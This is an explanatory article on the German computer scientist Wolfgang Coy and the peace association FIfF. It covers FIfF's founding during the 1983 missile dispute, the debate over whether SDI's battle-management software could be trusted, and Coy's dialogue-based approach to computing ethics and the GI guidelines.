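# Wolfgang Coy and FIfF: computer science, peace and the critique of military computing

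## Who is Wolfgang Coy, and why was FIfF founded?

Wolfgang Coy (born 1947) is a German computer scientist who helped establish *Informatik und Gesellschaft* ("computing and society") as a university subject in Germany. The subject covers the social, legal, cultural and ethical aspects of computing. Coy taught at the University of Bremen from 1979 to 1996 and then at Humboldt University in Berlin until 2013.

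FIfF is the Forum InformatikerInnen für Frieden und gesellschaftliche Verantwortung (Forum of Computer Scientists for Peace and Social Responsibility). About 250 computer specialists founded the association in Bonn in 1984, during the dispute over new nuclear missiles in West Germany. Coy served on its advisory board, and in 2018 it gave him its highest award, the Weizenbaum Medal.

### Coy's career

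Coy began as a theoretician. He studied electrical engineering, mathematics and philosophy at the Technische Hochschule Darmstadt, received his diploma in 1972, and completed a doctoral thesis on the complexity of hardware tests in 1975. He then held posts in Dortmund, Kaiserslautern and Paris. Hans-Jörg Kreowski, a theoretical computer scientist who later chaired FIfF, remembers meeting him at a conference in Poland in 1977, when Coy was working out how automata could escape from labyrinths.

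In 1979 Coy became one of the first professors of computer science at Bremen, where the department still had to build its degree programme. In FIfF's *Laudatio anlässlich der Verleihung der Weizenbaum-Medaille 2018 an Wolfgang Coy* (2018), Kreowski writes that the programme made project work compulsory, along with the study of computing and society. Kreowski joined the department in 1982, and he, Coy and the computer-art pioneer Frieder Nake soon formed what he calls an informal triumvirate. In a birthday tribute that FIfF-Kommunikation (2012) reprinted, Kreowski describes their shared conviction that scientists are responsible for the social effects of their work and cannot confine themselves to its technical side.

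Coy's books show his interests widening. *Industrieroboter* (1985) places industrial robots in a line of attempts since the Renaissance to build a "second creation", and in its last part Coy attacks the ambition to build thinking machines. In 1989 he and L. Bonsiepen published a critique of expert systems, programs meant to reproduce specialists' judgment. In 1992 Coy called for a "theory of informatics" that would rest on more than mathematics and cover the uses and social consequences of computing. He also coined the term "Turing galaxy", after the "Gutenberg galaxy" of the printed book, for a culture that computers transform as deeply as printing once did.

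Coy concentrated on this field from 1996, when he held the Humboldt chair for computing in education and society. By Kreowski's account, Kreowski himself remained a theoretical computer scientist and commented on social questions for FIfF with a political purpose, while Coy made the relation between computing and society his subject of research. This difference helps to explain why Coy left so few statements on military matters.

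### The missile dispute of 1983

FIfF grew out of the crisis over new nuclear missiles in Western Europe. In December 1979 NATO took its "double-track" decision, which combined an offer of arms talks with a plan to station new medium-range missiles there. West Germany was to receive Pershing II ballistic missiles and cruise missiles to counter the Soviet SS-20s. Millions of West Germans protested with petitions, mass demonstrations, blockades and human chains, and the protests peaked in the "hot autumn" of 1983. That year President Reagan also announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to intercept missiles partly from space.

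A second dispute at the time was over the census the federal government had planned for 1983, which many people saw as the beginning of a surveillance state. On 15 December 1983 the Federal Constitutional Court stopped the census and formulated a basic right to "informational self-determination", a person's right to decide how their own data is used. Streibl (2009), in *Das Forum InformatikerInnen für Frieden und gesellschaftliche Verantwortung (FIfF) e.V*, counts five covers of the news magazine *Der Spiegel* that year on the missiles and the resistance to them, and four on the census and surveillance. FIfF included both themes in its programme.

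Other professions had already organised. German doctors set up a section of the international physicians' movement against nuclear war in 1982, and in July 1983 more than 3,000 natural scientists met in Mainz to protest against nuclear arms. Computer scientists worried in particular that a fault in a computer system might start a war. An appeal titled "Informatiker warnen vor dem programmierten Atomkrieg" ("Computer scientists warn of programmed nuclear war") circulated in the summer of 1983. Several thousand computing professionals signed it, according to Hügel's *Atomkrieg aus Versehen* (2012).

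Five professors then took the argument to the Constitutional Court. Three of them, Klaus Haefner, Jörg Siekmann and Wilhelm Steinmüller, were computer scientists. Their complaint challenged West Germany's part in NATO's early-warning and decision system, the network of sensors, computers and command posts that was to detect a Soviet strike and prepare the response. Any decision to respond had to be made in the few minutes before Soviet missiles arrived, and the complainants argued that neither machines nor people could reliably tell a real attack from an apparent one in that time. They warned that a false alarm could therefore set off a Western "counterstrike", and that the Soviet reply would devastate West Germany. They cited errors in NORAD, the North American warning system, and later added data showing a false alarm almost every day at the middle level of decision. They concluded that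 the government was violating their rights to life and human dignity.

The court declined to hear the case. Hügel reports that the judges held that the size and nearness of the danger depended largely on the decisions of a foreign sovereign state, and that a court had no reliable way to establish such things in advance. The court therefore never tested the technical claim. Hügel concludes that people should act politically instead of relying on judges, and he sees the founding of FIfF as such a step. But the ruling did not prompt the founding, since the complainants were still submitting material in October 1984, when FIfF was four months old.

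### The founding in Bonn

The founders met at Bonn University on 2 June 1984. They modeled FIfF on an American association, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), which sent Alan Borning and Joseph Weizenbaum as representatives. Weizenbaum, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had fled Nazi Germany as a boy and was widely known for the early chatbot ELIZA and for his criticism of his own field. He brought Pentagon strategy papers that were hard to obtain in Germany. Christiane Floyd, later a professor of software engineering in Hamburg, became the first chair.

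FIfF was founded on 2 June 1984, although Kreowski's editorial for its twentieth anniversary in 2004 says that about 250 computer scientists met in Bonn in the autumn of 1984. FIfF-Kommunikation's *40 Jahre FIfF* (2024) quotes a report on the new association from the *Frankfurter Rundschau* of 4 June 1984. It also reprints part of the founding declaration from FIfF's August 1984 newsletter, which gives the date as 2 June and the attendance as about 250. In the same newsletter, Kreowski himself described 2 June as a possibly "memorable day" (translated) for West German computer science. "Autumn" was evidently a slip, and there was only one founding meeting.

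The declaration opens with concern that information technology is increasingly entangled with armaments and that this is militarising the discipline. It commits the members to collecting and discussing knowledge about how information technology affects society and the environment, at first mainly through its military uses. According to Kreowski's more specific article in the newsletter, FIfF was to investigate, criticise and publicise the use of computers in armament and in preparing for and waging war, and to point out alternatives. In the longer run, it was also to deal with the use of computers to destroy jobs and exercise state control. The *Frankfurter Rundschau* likewise reported that the members wanted to face their responsibility for automation and the loss of jobs.

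The founders argued about how much of this belonged in the name, particularly the word "peace". The name they chose combines peace with social responsibility. Klaus-Peter Löhr explained in the first newsletter that "peace" stood for the occasion of the founding and the current focus of work, while "social responsibility" meant that criticism would extend beyond military applications to issues such as automation and data protection. Looking back in 2024, Floyd said that FIfF had never opposed technical innovation itself, only the misuse of information technology and misguided claims about what it could do.

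A team in Kaiserslautern compiled the newsletter, the *Rundbrief*, from 1984 to 1987. A quarterly journal, *FIfF-Kommunikation*, initially edited in Munich, replaced it in 1988. That year the association also changed "Informatiker" in its name to "InformatikerInnen", a spelling that includes women.

### The refusal of the Gesellschaft für Informatik

Computer scientists in West Germany already had a professional body, the Gesellschaft für Informatik (GI), when the critics founded FIfF. In *Kein Problem! Alles klar, oder …?*, his speech on receiving the medal, Coy (2018) says FIfF was founded because, during the missile debate, the GI's presidium declared itself not responsible for ethical questions of computing. He adds that nobody can now determine how far this reflected the members' views.

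Kreowski's 2004 editorial gives a narrower account of the founding. The professors behind the constitutional complaint wanted to inform GI members about it through an insert in *Informatik-Spektrum*, the society's journal, which was a usual way to reach them. The GI's executive board refused to distribute the insert. Some computer scientists regarded the refusal as censorship, and Kreowski calls the founding of FIfF one consequence.

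The two accounts are compatible but differ. Kreowski reports a single decision by the executive board, while Coy describes a general position taken by the presidium, a different body of the society. The presidium may have stated its position when the insert was refused, or Coy may have turned the episode into a general principle 34 years later. Neither man quotes a resolution or letter from the GI, and both speak from FIfF's side of the dispute. Kreowski's account is more solid because it identifies a specific document and refusal.

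The GI's later actions lend Coy's version some support. By his chronology, the Association for Computing Machinery, the largest American society in the field, had a code of professional conduct in 1972, while the GI adopted its first Ethical Guidelines only in 1994. The change began in 1987, when the presidium agreed to members' request for a working group on "Informatik und Verantwortung" ("computing and responsibility"). That year the society's journal, *Informatik-Spektrum*, printed a full-length article on computer-based early-warning systems by Siekmann, one of the five complainants, and Karl H. Bläsius. The GI's board had kept the same subject out of an insert four years earlier. Coy also took part in the change. Coy, Feuerstein and colleagues (1988) presented *Informatik und Verantwortung*, a paper with fourteen authors, at the GI's annual conference.

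Other accounts of the founding give the GI a smaller role or leave it out. The 1984 declaration begins with armaments. Floyd recalls the Pershings and SS-20s facing each other, the fear of nuclear war by intention or by mistake, and the census. Streibl does not mention the GI in his account of the founding and places FIfF in the series of professional peace groups that began with the doctors. Those groups arose without any quarrel with the GI, so computer scientists might well have formed one anyway. They organised because of the missiles, and the GI's refusal helps to explain why they did so outside their own society, though Coy notes that almost all FIfF members belonged to the GI and remained in it.

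### Coy's ties to FIfF

The known contacts between Coy and the association begin four years after its founding:

- **1988:** Coy gave one of the main lectures at FIfF's annual conference in Hamburg, as Streibl, then a student, recalls. FIfF-Kommunikation (1988) had announced the conference under the title "ComputerArbeit" ("computer work").
- **1994:** Coy brought greetings to FIfF's tenth annual conference, in Bremen, as spokesman of GI Section 8, the society's section for computing and society.
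- **2001:** He sat on a panel about computing and war at the annual conference in Bremen, which Radio Bremen broadcast live.
- **2012:** *FIfF-Kommunikation* marked his 65th birthday with Kreowski's tribute.
- **2016:** He gave a talk at FIfF's annual conference.
- **2018:** The journal reprinted an article of his and published his obituary of Jürgen Friedrich, who had held the Bremen chair for computing and society. On 29 September FIfF awarded him the Weizenbaum Medal.
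- **Dates unknown:** Coy was a member of FIfF's advisory board.

Coy's 1994 greeting is the most telling of the early entries because he delivered it on behalf of the GI, whose refusal had helped to bring about FIfF. Streibl quotes him as telling the conference that "FIfF should politically continue to play the watchdog role it has always played" (translated). This encouragement came from the GI's own section for computing and society, ten years after FIfF was founded.

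It is not known when Coy joined FIfF or whether he wrote for the *Rundbrief* between 1984 and 1987. He was a professor at Bremen when a peace initiative formed in his department in 1983, and he worked closely with Kreowski, a founding member of FIfF. He and Garstka later edited *Wovon*, a memorial volume for Steinmüller, one of the complainants of 1983. These connections do not show that Coy was at the Bonn meeting or that he was a founder. Kreowski does not call him a founder in his laudatory speech, which follows Coy's career in detail. Coy's curriculum vitae, *Prof. Dr. Wolfgang Coy*, last revised in December 2012, lists his offices in the GI and in the International Federation for Information Processing but no role in FIfF.

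FIfF gave Coy the medal for his scholarship, citing his "extraordinary services" (translated) to computing and society as a field of teaching and research. Kreowski focuses in his speech on the theory of informatics, the Turing galaxy and the students Coy trained. He mentions the military only once in his praise of Coy, in a list of the areas of life that computers have changed.

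## Why did FIfF oppose SDI and computerised warfare, and what part did Coy play?

FIfF's members opposed SDI because they thought nobody could write software reliable enough to run a missile defence, an argument that came mainly from the software engineer David Parnas. They also saw the programme as the latest example of military money steering computer science, an argument that Kreowski and other FIfF authors developed. No text by Coy on SDI is known, and his earliest known public discussion of computing and war was on the radio in 2001.

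### What the software had to do

When Reagan announced SDI in March 1983, he asked scientists for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The planned defence had several layers of weapons, on the ground and in orbit. In a journal issue by Richter, Lübkemeier and Risse-Kappen (1985), Claus Richter, a colonel in the West German army, divides a missile's flight into four phases. During the boost phase, which lasts a few minutes, the missile is large, hot and easy to see, and still carries all its warheads. Over the next few minutes it releases them, along with decoys. Warheads and decoys then coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes, and the defence has to tell them apart. Finally, the warheads re-enter the atmosphere. The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), a report by the Pentagon's advisory panel on computing for SDI, puts this last phase at as little as 40 seconds.

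A single missile could carry about ten warheads. *"Star Wars" Revisited* (Bowyer, 2002), a teaching unit on the dispute, describes an assumed attack of tens of thousands of warheads among hundreds of thousands of decoys. The "battle management" software had to warn of the attack, work out its origin and destination, and track every object. It then had to pick out the warheads, assign each one to a sensor and a weapon, aim, and check whether the shot had hit. Richter found some of the official reasons for SDI convincing, but he considered this software the greatest technical challenge and noted that nobody could ever test the system as a whole.

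### Parnas's argument

Parnas had spent more than eight years working on software for military aircraft and had never objected to defence research. In June 1985 the SDI Organization, the Pentagon office that ran the programme, appointed him to its computing panel. He attended one meeting and resigned on 28 June, submitting eight short essays with his resignation. Parnas (1985) insists in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* that his conclusions rest on engineering, not politics.

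He starts from a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. Continuous functions describe the behaviour of a bridge or an amplifier, so a small change in the load produces a small change in the result, and an engineer can infer a great deal from a few tests. A program has an enormous number of separate states and offers no such assurance. Programmers make it reliable by using it, finding the errors and correcting them. Parnas argues that SDI ruled this out:

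1. **Nobody knows the targets.** Programmers have to build in assumptions about how enemy missiles and decoys look and move, and the enemy can change these on the day of battle. An attack may also knock out sensors, computers and the links between them, so the programmers cannot know which parts of their own system will be working.
2. **Nobody can run a realistic test.** No one had ever put a large program into service without extensive trials under realistic conditions. Even aircraft software, which crews test in flight, shows new errors in combat.
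3. **There is no time for repairs.** The US Navy flew programmers out to its ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam they left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. A war of 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for this.
4. **So nobody has good reason to trust the system.** The program might happen to work, but its owners could not know that beforehand, and nuclear weapons would remain a threat.

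The argument is about what anyone could know, and Bowyer points out that Parnas expressly made it independent of the program's size. Critics still often cited the size, and Kreowski mentioned 10 million lines of code in 1986. If we assume, purely for illustration, that one error per 1,000 lines survives all testing, a program of that length would still contain 10,000 errors, though many might be harmless. All four of Parnas's difficulties would also apply to a much smaller program.

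Other complex systems have some of these difficulties. Bowyer compares SDI with chess programs, telephone exchanges, the space shuttle, nuclear power plants and fighter jets on six properties that complicate design and testing, such as hard deadlines and an opponent who tries to fool the system, and finds that only SDI has all six in full. Parnas remarked that NASA can postpone a launch, but a president cannot ring Moscow to postpone a war.

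Others shared Parnas's doubts. Jacky, in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, recalls explaining the software problem in *The Atlantic* in June 1985, before Parnas resigned, and Lin (1985), in *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense*, warned that reliable software for the task might be impossible. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, objected in a draft note, *Computing for SDI* (1985), that no law of computer science prevents the verification of even the most complex programs. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks large programs can't be verified in principle, but a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and the specification for SDI depended on what the Soviet Union would do.

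### The defenders' reply

The panel that Parnas had left finished its report in December 1985. Its members accepted much of his case, agreeing that a program of this size would inevitably contain errors and could not be tested at full scale short of war. They also criticised the contractors, who had designed the sensors and weapons first and expected battle management to account for less than five percent of the total cost.

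The panel still judged the software feasible within several years if the designers changed the whole system's structure. The contractors had planned around a central database that tracked every object. The panel preferred loosely connected "battle groups" of satellites that could fight with local information. Two groups might waste shots on the same warhead, but the panel estimated that tight coordination would improve performance by only about 20 percent. In return, a fault in one group would be less likely to spread, so errors could be "first minimized and then tolerated". The panel cited the space shuttle, whose software errors had delayed launches but had never occurred in the critical code for ascent and descent.

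The looser design was also meant to solve the problem of testing. The panel observed that the United States had never tested its whole nuclear missile force either, but trusted it because one missile's failure does not generally cause another's. If missiles hit their targets in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect about four fifths of a large salvo to hit. If battle groups were equally independent, engineers could test a few and infer how the rest would perform.

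This reply depends on the assumption that the battle groups would fail independently. Parnas had already written that fault-tolerant software succeeds only under certain conditions, including that its components fail independently. Battle groups running the same program would share its mistakes, and a decoy that fooled one of them would probably fool the others. The panel's design would limit the damage from a broken satellite or a crashed computer, but it would not help the engineers find out whether they had guessed the Soviet decoys correctly.

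Parnas and the panel also judged the programme by different standards. Parnas held it to Reagan's promise. The panel did not expect early versions to be "near-perfect" and valued them for making Soviet planners unsure that an attack would succeed, which even an unreliable defence might do. In 1985 CPSR sponsored a debate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which Parnas and Weizenbaum faced two members of the panel, Charles Seitz and Danny Cohen. According to Bowyer, Seitz argued that engineers could build the system but did not explain how they would test it. Bowyer considers Parnas's technical argument essentially correct, but he is less sure that it holds for a defence against a handful of missiles from a small state, where designers might include enough spare capacity to cover some failures.

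### Kreowski's case against military computing

The West German magazine *Kursbuch* printed a translation of Parnas's essays in March 1986. In February 1987 the GI's journal published his article *Warum ich an SDI nicht mitarbeite* ("Why I am not working on SDI") (Parnas, 1987), which presents his refusal as a matter of professional responsibility.

Kreowski used Parnas's letter as a source for his talk at FIfF's third annual conference, in Berlin in 1986. The published version, Kreowski (1987), in *Informatik und Militär*, opens with a fictional news bulletin set sometime between 1995 and 2005. The computers aboard seven American battle stations in orbit report an attack. The president orders three nuclear missiles fired at targets around Moscow, and the Soviet Union retaliates from its submarines. It then emerges that technicians had partly shut off the stations' power by radio for a test,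 and that a design and programming error had caused the computers to report this as an attack. A commission of inquiry blames a chain of unlucky circumstances and recommends measures against human error.

The story is satire, written in the year of the *Challenger* and Chernobyl disasters. Kreowski complained that officials blame people after such accidents so that nobody has to reconsider the technology. Unlike Parnas, who expected the defence to fail when the missiles came, Kreowski feared that it would start a war by mistake, as the complainants of 1983 had feared of the early-warning system. The Eastport panel argued instead that SDI's sensors need not trigger any automatic response and might give people more time to decide. Kreowski's story partly answers this argument, because in it the president, not a machine, approves the nuclear strike on the basis of a false report.

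The rest of the talk places SDI in a line of military projects. Kreowski begins with ENIAC, the electronic computer completed in 1945 to calculate ballistic tables, and SAGE, the computerised American air-defence system of the 1950s. He continues with software engineering, which in his account developed in the 1970s to deal with costly and unreliable military programs, and with the programming language Ada. He then covers the Pentagon's 1980s research programmes in chips, software and artificial intelligence before reaching SDI.

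He conceded that direct military work was a rather small part of computer science, but argued that the armed forces would take up almost any promising civilian result because they were the richest customer and the one most willing to buy unfinished technology. He called the outcome *zivilitärisch*, blending the German words for "civilian" and "military". Projects moved between civilian and military use in both directions. Ada and packet-switched networks gradually lost their military label, while the Pentagon copied Japan's civilian programme for a new generation of computers. He predicted that SDI money would attract hundreds or even thousands of computer scientists.

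Kreowski supports this with examples but gives no figures for the military share of research funding, so he shows that military demand influenced the field but not how strongly. Parnas's resignation letter, which FIfF-Kommunikation (2009) reprints, offers some insider support. Parnas wrote that at the panel's first meeting he "could see the dollar figures dazzling everyone involved". But he drew the narrower conclusion that most of the money would be wasted and that the SDI Organization was the wrong body to hand it out.

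In a 1985 text, reprinted as Kreowski (2012), in *Neue Militärtechnik*, Kreowski had described himself as an interested layman in military matters and called computing a "court supplier" (translated) of ideas for destruction. The 1986 talk ends with a call to work out the "utopia of a disarmed informatics" (translated), whose results would be useless for war. He did not say how to do this, and his own account of dual use (the use of the same technology for civilian and military purposes) suggests that it would be hard. If the armed forces can adopt almost any advance in reliability or image processing, changing research topics will not keep the results from them.

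### From SDI to the Gulf War

FIfF's work on military computing went beyond SDI. Bernhardt (2011), a founding member of FIfF, lists two early collections in *Mahnen und Aufklären*, from 1983 and 1984, containing what she regards as the first scholarly history in German of computing's links with the military, by Reinhard Keil. She remembers that many computer scientists thought it disloyal to their field even to ask about military influence. By her account, this attitude ended with the Gulf War of 1990–91, when television showed "intelligent" munitions hitting their targets. In 1994–95 the German parliament's office for technology assessment commissioned FIfF to study information technology in warfare and its consequences for arms control.

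The Gulf War also changed the argument. FIfF's main argument against SDI had been that the computers would fail. In 1991 Bernhardt and Ingo Ruhmann wrote that computers had made war winnable again for advanced states, and therefore usable as a political option. This claim gives a reason to oppose even weapons that work. Bernhardt kept the older objection too, and in 2011 she still held that computers had become no more reliable.

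Critics on the left had wanted an argument of the second kind all along. In 1986 the Marxist magazine *MSZ* commented on a dispute between the physicist Hans-Peter Dürr and Hans Rühle, head of planning at the West German defence ministry. Opponents of SDI had objected that even one percent of the Soviet arsenal, about 100 warheads, would do unacceptable damage if it got through. Rühle replied that 100 warheads were useless against some 2,000 hardened targets and would leave the United States able to retaliate, so even an imperfect shield would deter an attack. *Irrwege der SDI-Kritik*, the *MSZ* article, argues that Rühle wins on these terms. It says that scientists who ask whether SDI is feasible or worth its cost have already accepted the planners' standards and do not challenge NATO's political purpose.

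This objection applies best to Parnas, who had deliberately left politics out. Technical doubts do not settle whether a government should pursue such a programme. Bowyer notes that some of Reagan's supporters credit SDI with helping to bring down the Soviet Union, whether or not it could have worked. *MSZ* was less fair to Dürr, who had suggested to trade unionists in September 1985 that the most publicised aspects of SDI might be a smokescreen (Dürr, 1985). The magazine did not mention FIfF, and Kreowski had said in his talk that the only sure remedy was to remove the economic and social conditions that make wars possible.

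The United States never built the system. In a 2009 comment for FIfF-Kommunikation, Parnas quoted a 2003 email from a software architect at the American missile-defence agency, who wrote that the problems Parnas had identified in the 1980s were still unsolved. Parnas concluded that people can escape the nuclear threat only by accepting that no country has a right to such weapons.

### Is computing a child of war?

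Kreowski's history raises the question of whether computing owes its existence to war. *Digitalisierung in der frühen Bundeswehr* (Funke, 2018) quotes the media theorist Friedrich Kittler's thesis that war was the "father of all innovations in transmission technology" (translated), and notes that he included the computer among these innovations, as a machine for deciphering secret radio messages.

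Coy touched on the subject in his talk at FIfF's 2016 conference, which survives in a summary, FIfF-Kommunikation's *An den Enden der Informatik* (2017). He named the ARPANET, the Pentagon-funded research network, as the technical forerunner of today's digital networks, and SAGE as the basis of the ARPANET. He noted the irony that SAGE was designed to stop Soviet bombers, but by the time it was finished both sides had moved on to intercontinental missiles. The summary gives no evidence for Coy's claim that the ARPANET was based on SAGE, and does not explain whether he meant shared technology, people or funding. Kreowski had mentioned both SAGE and packet-switched networks in 1986 without saying that one led to the other. He had also called such networks purely military in origin, whereas Coy stressed that civilian parts of the universities used the ARPANET too.

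In *Computers During World War Two* (1997), a study on the website of Coy's group at Humboldt University, Goldstrasz and Pantle argue against Kittler that new media can arise without war. They grant that war encourages new media, because each side keeps breaking the other's codes and both need new ones. Their counterexample is Konrad Zuse, the German engineer who built program-controlled computers during the Second World War independently of the Allied codebreakers. They count his work as non-military, which is disputable, since an aircraft manufacturer employed him during the war. Even if their description is accurate, one civilian inventor refutes only the claim that new media need a war, not Kreowski's more modest claim that military money shaped the field after 1945.

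The conclusion is Goldstrasz and Pantle's and not necessarily Coy's, although it appears on his group's website. The Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *Research Areas* page also lists a project on knowledge and digital media that Coy's group ran with Kittler. Coy evidently worked with people on both sides of this argument.

### Coy and the campaign

Nothing connects Coy directly with FIfF's campaign against SDI. The bibliography of Kreowski's 1986 talk lists 26 items, several by colleagues in Bremen but none by Coy. Bernhardt names seventeen people besides Keil who wrote on computing and the military in FIfF's early years, including Kreowski and Nake but not Coy. As a close colleague of Kreowski and Nake, Coy almost certainly knew of the campaign. He may have shared their view, but no known source records his opinion of SDI. When he praised FIfF's "watchdog role" in 1994, he was speaking of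 its political work in general.

Coy's link to FIfF's opposition to computerised warfare is firmer for 2001. FIfF held its annual conference in Bremen from 28 to 30 September, less than three weeks after the attacks of 11 September. The organisers added an international lawyer to the programme and, with the "war against terror" approaching, retitled a discussion they had already planned "Informatik und Krieg: Das Ende der Machbarkeiten" (roughly, "Computing and war: the end of the feasible"). Streibl records that Coy, Parnas, Kreowski, Ralf Bendrath and Nazir Peroz took part and that Wolfgang Hagen of Radio Bremen chaired. The members also adopted an appeal for peace and freedom, warning that governments would use the attacks as a pretext for more surveillance and would place Muslim residents under general suspicion.

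On 30 September FIfF gave Parnas its prize. Nake said in his speech that Parnas's protest had contributed to Reagan's quiet retreat from the promise to make nuclear weapons obsolete, though the published extract contains no evidence for this. By then the American government was pursuing missile defence again, and Parnas, who had made the case against SDI's software, had just appeared with Coy on a broadcast panel about war. No recording or transcript of the broadcast is known, so what Coy said cannot be established for now.

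## How does Coy think computer scientists should exercise responsibility?

Coy thinks computer scientists should work out what they are responsible for by debating concrete conflicts with people who see those conflicts differently. He gives no list of forbidden work, military or civilian. He stated this view most fully in his speech accepting the Weizenbaum Medal in 2018, thirty years after he and thirteen colleagues presented the GI's first paper on responsibility.

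### Why a proof is a poor model for ethics

In the speech, Coy asks what academics since antiquity have accepted as a good argument. He begins with Socrates, who questioned people in the marketplace of Athens and wrote nothing down. Coy thinks Plato spoiled this practice. In many of Plato's dialogues a young pupil merely agrees that Socrates is right, and Coy sees the same pattern in modern schools and universities. Euclid instead set out axioms and rules for geometry, so that anyone who accepts them must also accept the theorems.

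Coy then follows Euclid's model through the centuries. Newton gave physics its own axioms. Leibniz hoped to do something similar for language, so that two people in a dispute could say "Calculemus" ("let us calculate") and find out who was right. Around 1900 David Hilbert urged mathematicians to put arithmetic on an axiomatic foundation, and Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead attempted it. Kurt Gödel later proved that no such system for arithmetic can be both complete and free of contradiction. Coy places Alan Turing's abstract model of computation and John von Neumann's design for the computer in the same tradition, so computer scientists inherit this style of reasoning.

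He calls the style "monological and monotonic" (translated). It is monological because one person can do a proof alone. Coy does not define "monotonic", but in logic it means that a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more premises are added. Ethical judgements lack this property. A programmer may conclude that there is nothing wrong with writing image-recognition software, then change her mind when she learns that the customer will connect it to a gun. If she reasons alone, she may never think to ask about the customer.

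Coy argues that a proof does not require a second person, although mathematicians do discuss and check each other's proofs. He mentions the logician Paul Lorenzen, who developed a method of proof in the form of a dialogue, but remarks that Lorenzen is really arguing with himself. In his view, an ethical conflict requires discussion with others because the participants disagree but share an interest in a solution. For this kind of discussion, he looks to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who treats dialogue as a way for people of good will to reach understanding, and to the English-speaking tradition of "critical thinking", which he traces to experiments by Edward Glaser at Columbia University in 1941.

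Coy wants discussion as well as logic. He insists that there are facts and no "alternative facts", and that nobody should get away with an illogical argument. He also has a practical reason for wanting discussion. Developers build systems wrongly, he says, because they misunderstood the requirements or because the requirements were senseless, and in both cases people should have talked to each other first.

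### After the bombs and gas chambers

In the one passage of his speech on military technology, Coy discusses the "Bekenntnis des Ingenieurs", a creed on the engineer's responsibility that the Association of German Engineers (VDI) drew up a few years after the Second World War. He reads it as a reaction to the atomic bomb, bombers, tanks and gas chambers, which had challenged the "neutral" position of engineers who developed technology further and took no interest in what others did with it. He describes the war as largely a technical one, in which enormous advances did not serve people.

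Coy has reservations about the creed. He says it avoids the language of fascism by going back to an earlier one, and so sounds like the theologians of around 1900, full of good will but unpractised. He quotes with amusement its demand that engineers put the honour of their profession above purely economic advantage, which he finds hard to reconcile with the start-up mentality. Still, he calls the creed FIfF's point of reference within German engineering.

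In this passage Coy rejects the idea that engineers can leave the uses of their work to others. He does not say that they should refuse all weapons work, or which kinds they might accept, so someone who agrees with him still has to judge each project.

### Guidelines without penalties

The 1988 paper by Coy and colleagues came from the working group on computing and responsibility that the GI had set up a year earlier. The GI's journal printed a version in 1989, with Karl-Heinz Rödiger as first author. In that version, Coy and colleagues call their working group "Grenzen eines verantwortbaren Einsatzes von Informationstechnik" ("Limits of a responsible use of information technology"), a more pointed name than the one Coy later used. Coy regards the group's work as a leap forward for the GI. He says FIfF did not need such a paper because responsibility was its "genetic heritage" (translated).

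The Ethical Guidelines of 1994 grew out of this work. The GI asked its members to confirm them, and Coy recalls that perhaps 20 voted against and hundreds in favour. He adds that not every member can be expected to respond to such a vote. His figures suggest little organised opposition but do not measure how many members cared. The GI revised the text substantially in 2004 and again in 2018. For the 2018 version, the drafters worked through 150 comments, many of them submitted online, and the presidium then spent a whole evening on the wording. Coy said he was very satisfied with the result and somewhat exhausted.

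The American and British societies had adopted codes earlier and attached more weight to them. Coy compares the British Computer Society to a trade union. It could expel members who broke its code, who then lost access to certain jobs, for example in the public sector, though he was unsure whether this still held in 2018. People who join the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) in the United States sign a commitment to follow its code. Coy says the GI "can't do that" (translated).

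The current text bears this out, although in the preamble the Gesellschaft für Informatik (2018) states that the society and its members commit themselves to following the guidelines, which sounds much like the ACM's undertaking. Article 12 only encourages members to be guided by them, and in a conflict the GI only tries to mediate. There is no complaints procedure and no penalty.

None of the twelve articles mentions the armed forces, weapons, war or peace. Several could still bear on military work:

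- **Article 8** asks researchers to be willing to discuss the effects of their work.
- **Article 9**, headed "civil courage", calls on members to defend human dignity even against laws and contracts. In justified exceptional cases this can include making abuses public.
- **Article 10** makes members responsible for the social effects of their work, which should improve living conditions locally and globally.
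- **Article 11** asks members to see that the people affected by a system have an appropriate part in its design, especially if others can use it to control or monitor them.

A pacifist could cite Article 10 against any weapon, but a developer of air defences could cite it too and add that the guidelines are based on the values of the German constitution, which provides for armed forces. The GI does not settle this dispute, and it says in the preamble that there can be no final instructions for moral conduct. The GI does not seem to have changed the guidelines since 2018. Federrath (2025) listed the same twelve articles in a lecture at the University of Hamburg in October 2025.

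### Learning to argue about cases

Because the guidelines leave so much open, members need practice in applying them. In 2009 the GI's ethics group, led by the computer scientist Debora Weber-Wulff, began to focus on discussing conflicts. That year it published a book of cases, *Gewissensbisse* ("pangs of conscience"), which Coy wrote with four others. A regular column in the society's journal followed, called "Gewissensbits", a pun on the book's title.

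Coy describes the method in his speech. Three or four people receive a one-page description of a conflict and proceed as follows:

1. They outline the problem.
2. They describe the case openly.
3. They discuss it. Everyone must disclose the interests they speak for, or at least answer truthfully when asked.
4. They sum up the discussion.
5. They should find a consensus, which ideally leads them to act together.

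In Coy's experience, the participants usually begin by saying that everything is clear. Someone then asks one of them to explain what is clear, and another objects that the explanation leaves something out. He once spent 45 minutes discussing a supposedly clear case with the president of the GI. By the end they had established what the case was about but had not found a solution.

In 2023, Class, Coy and colleagues published a second book, *Gewissensbisse*, which collects fifty cases, each followed by questions but no answer. The eight editors write in the introduction that a "dialogical logic" produces ethical insight, whereas the solution to a formula exists before anyone looks for it. This is very close to Coy's speech, which they reprint, but the introduction is a joint text. The editors also deny that all answers are equally good, and they take the inviolability of human dignity as common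 ground for all discussions.

The editors tested the cases in schools, at universities and at conferences. For a school class, they recommend at least ninety minutes, in which groups of three to five pupils read a case, discuss it for half an hour and present a possible solution on a poster. University teachers can instead assign each group one character and have it argue only from that character's point of view. For longer courses, the editors suggest asking whether work on modern weapons defends "Western values" or only the profits of arms companies. A seminar of this kind at the Technical University of Munich has had up to 350 applicants for twelve places. These applications show strong demand for such courses but don't measure whether students who take them later act differently at work.

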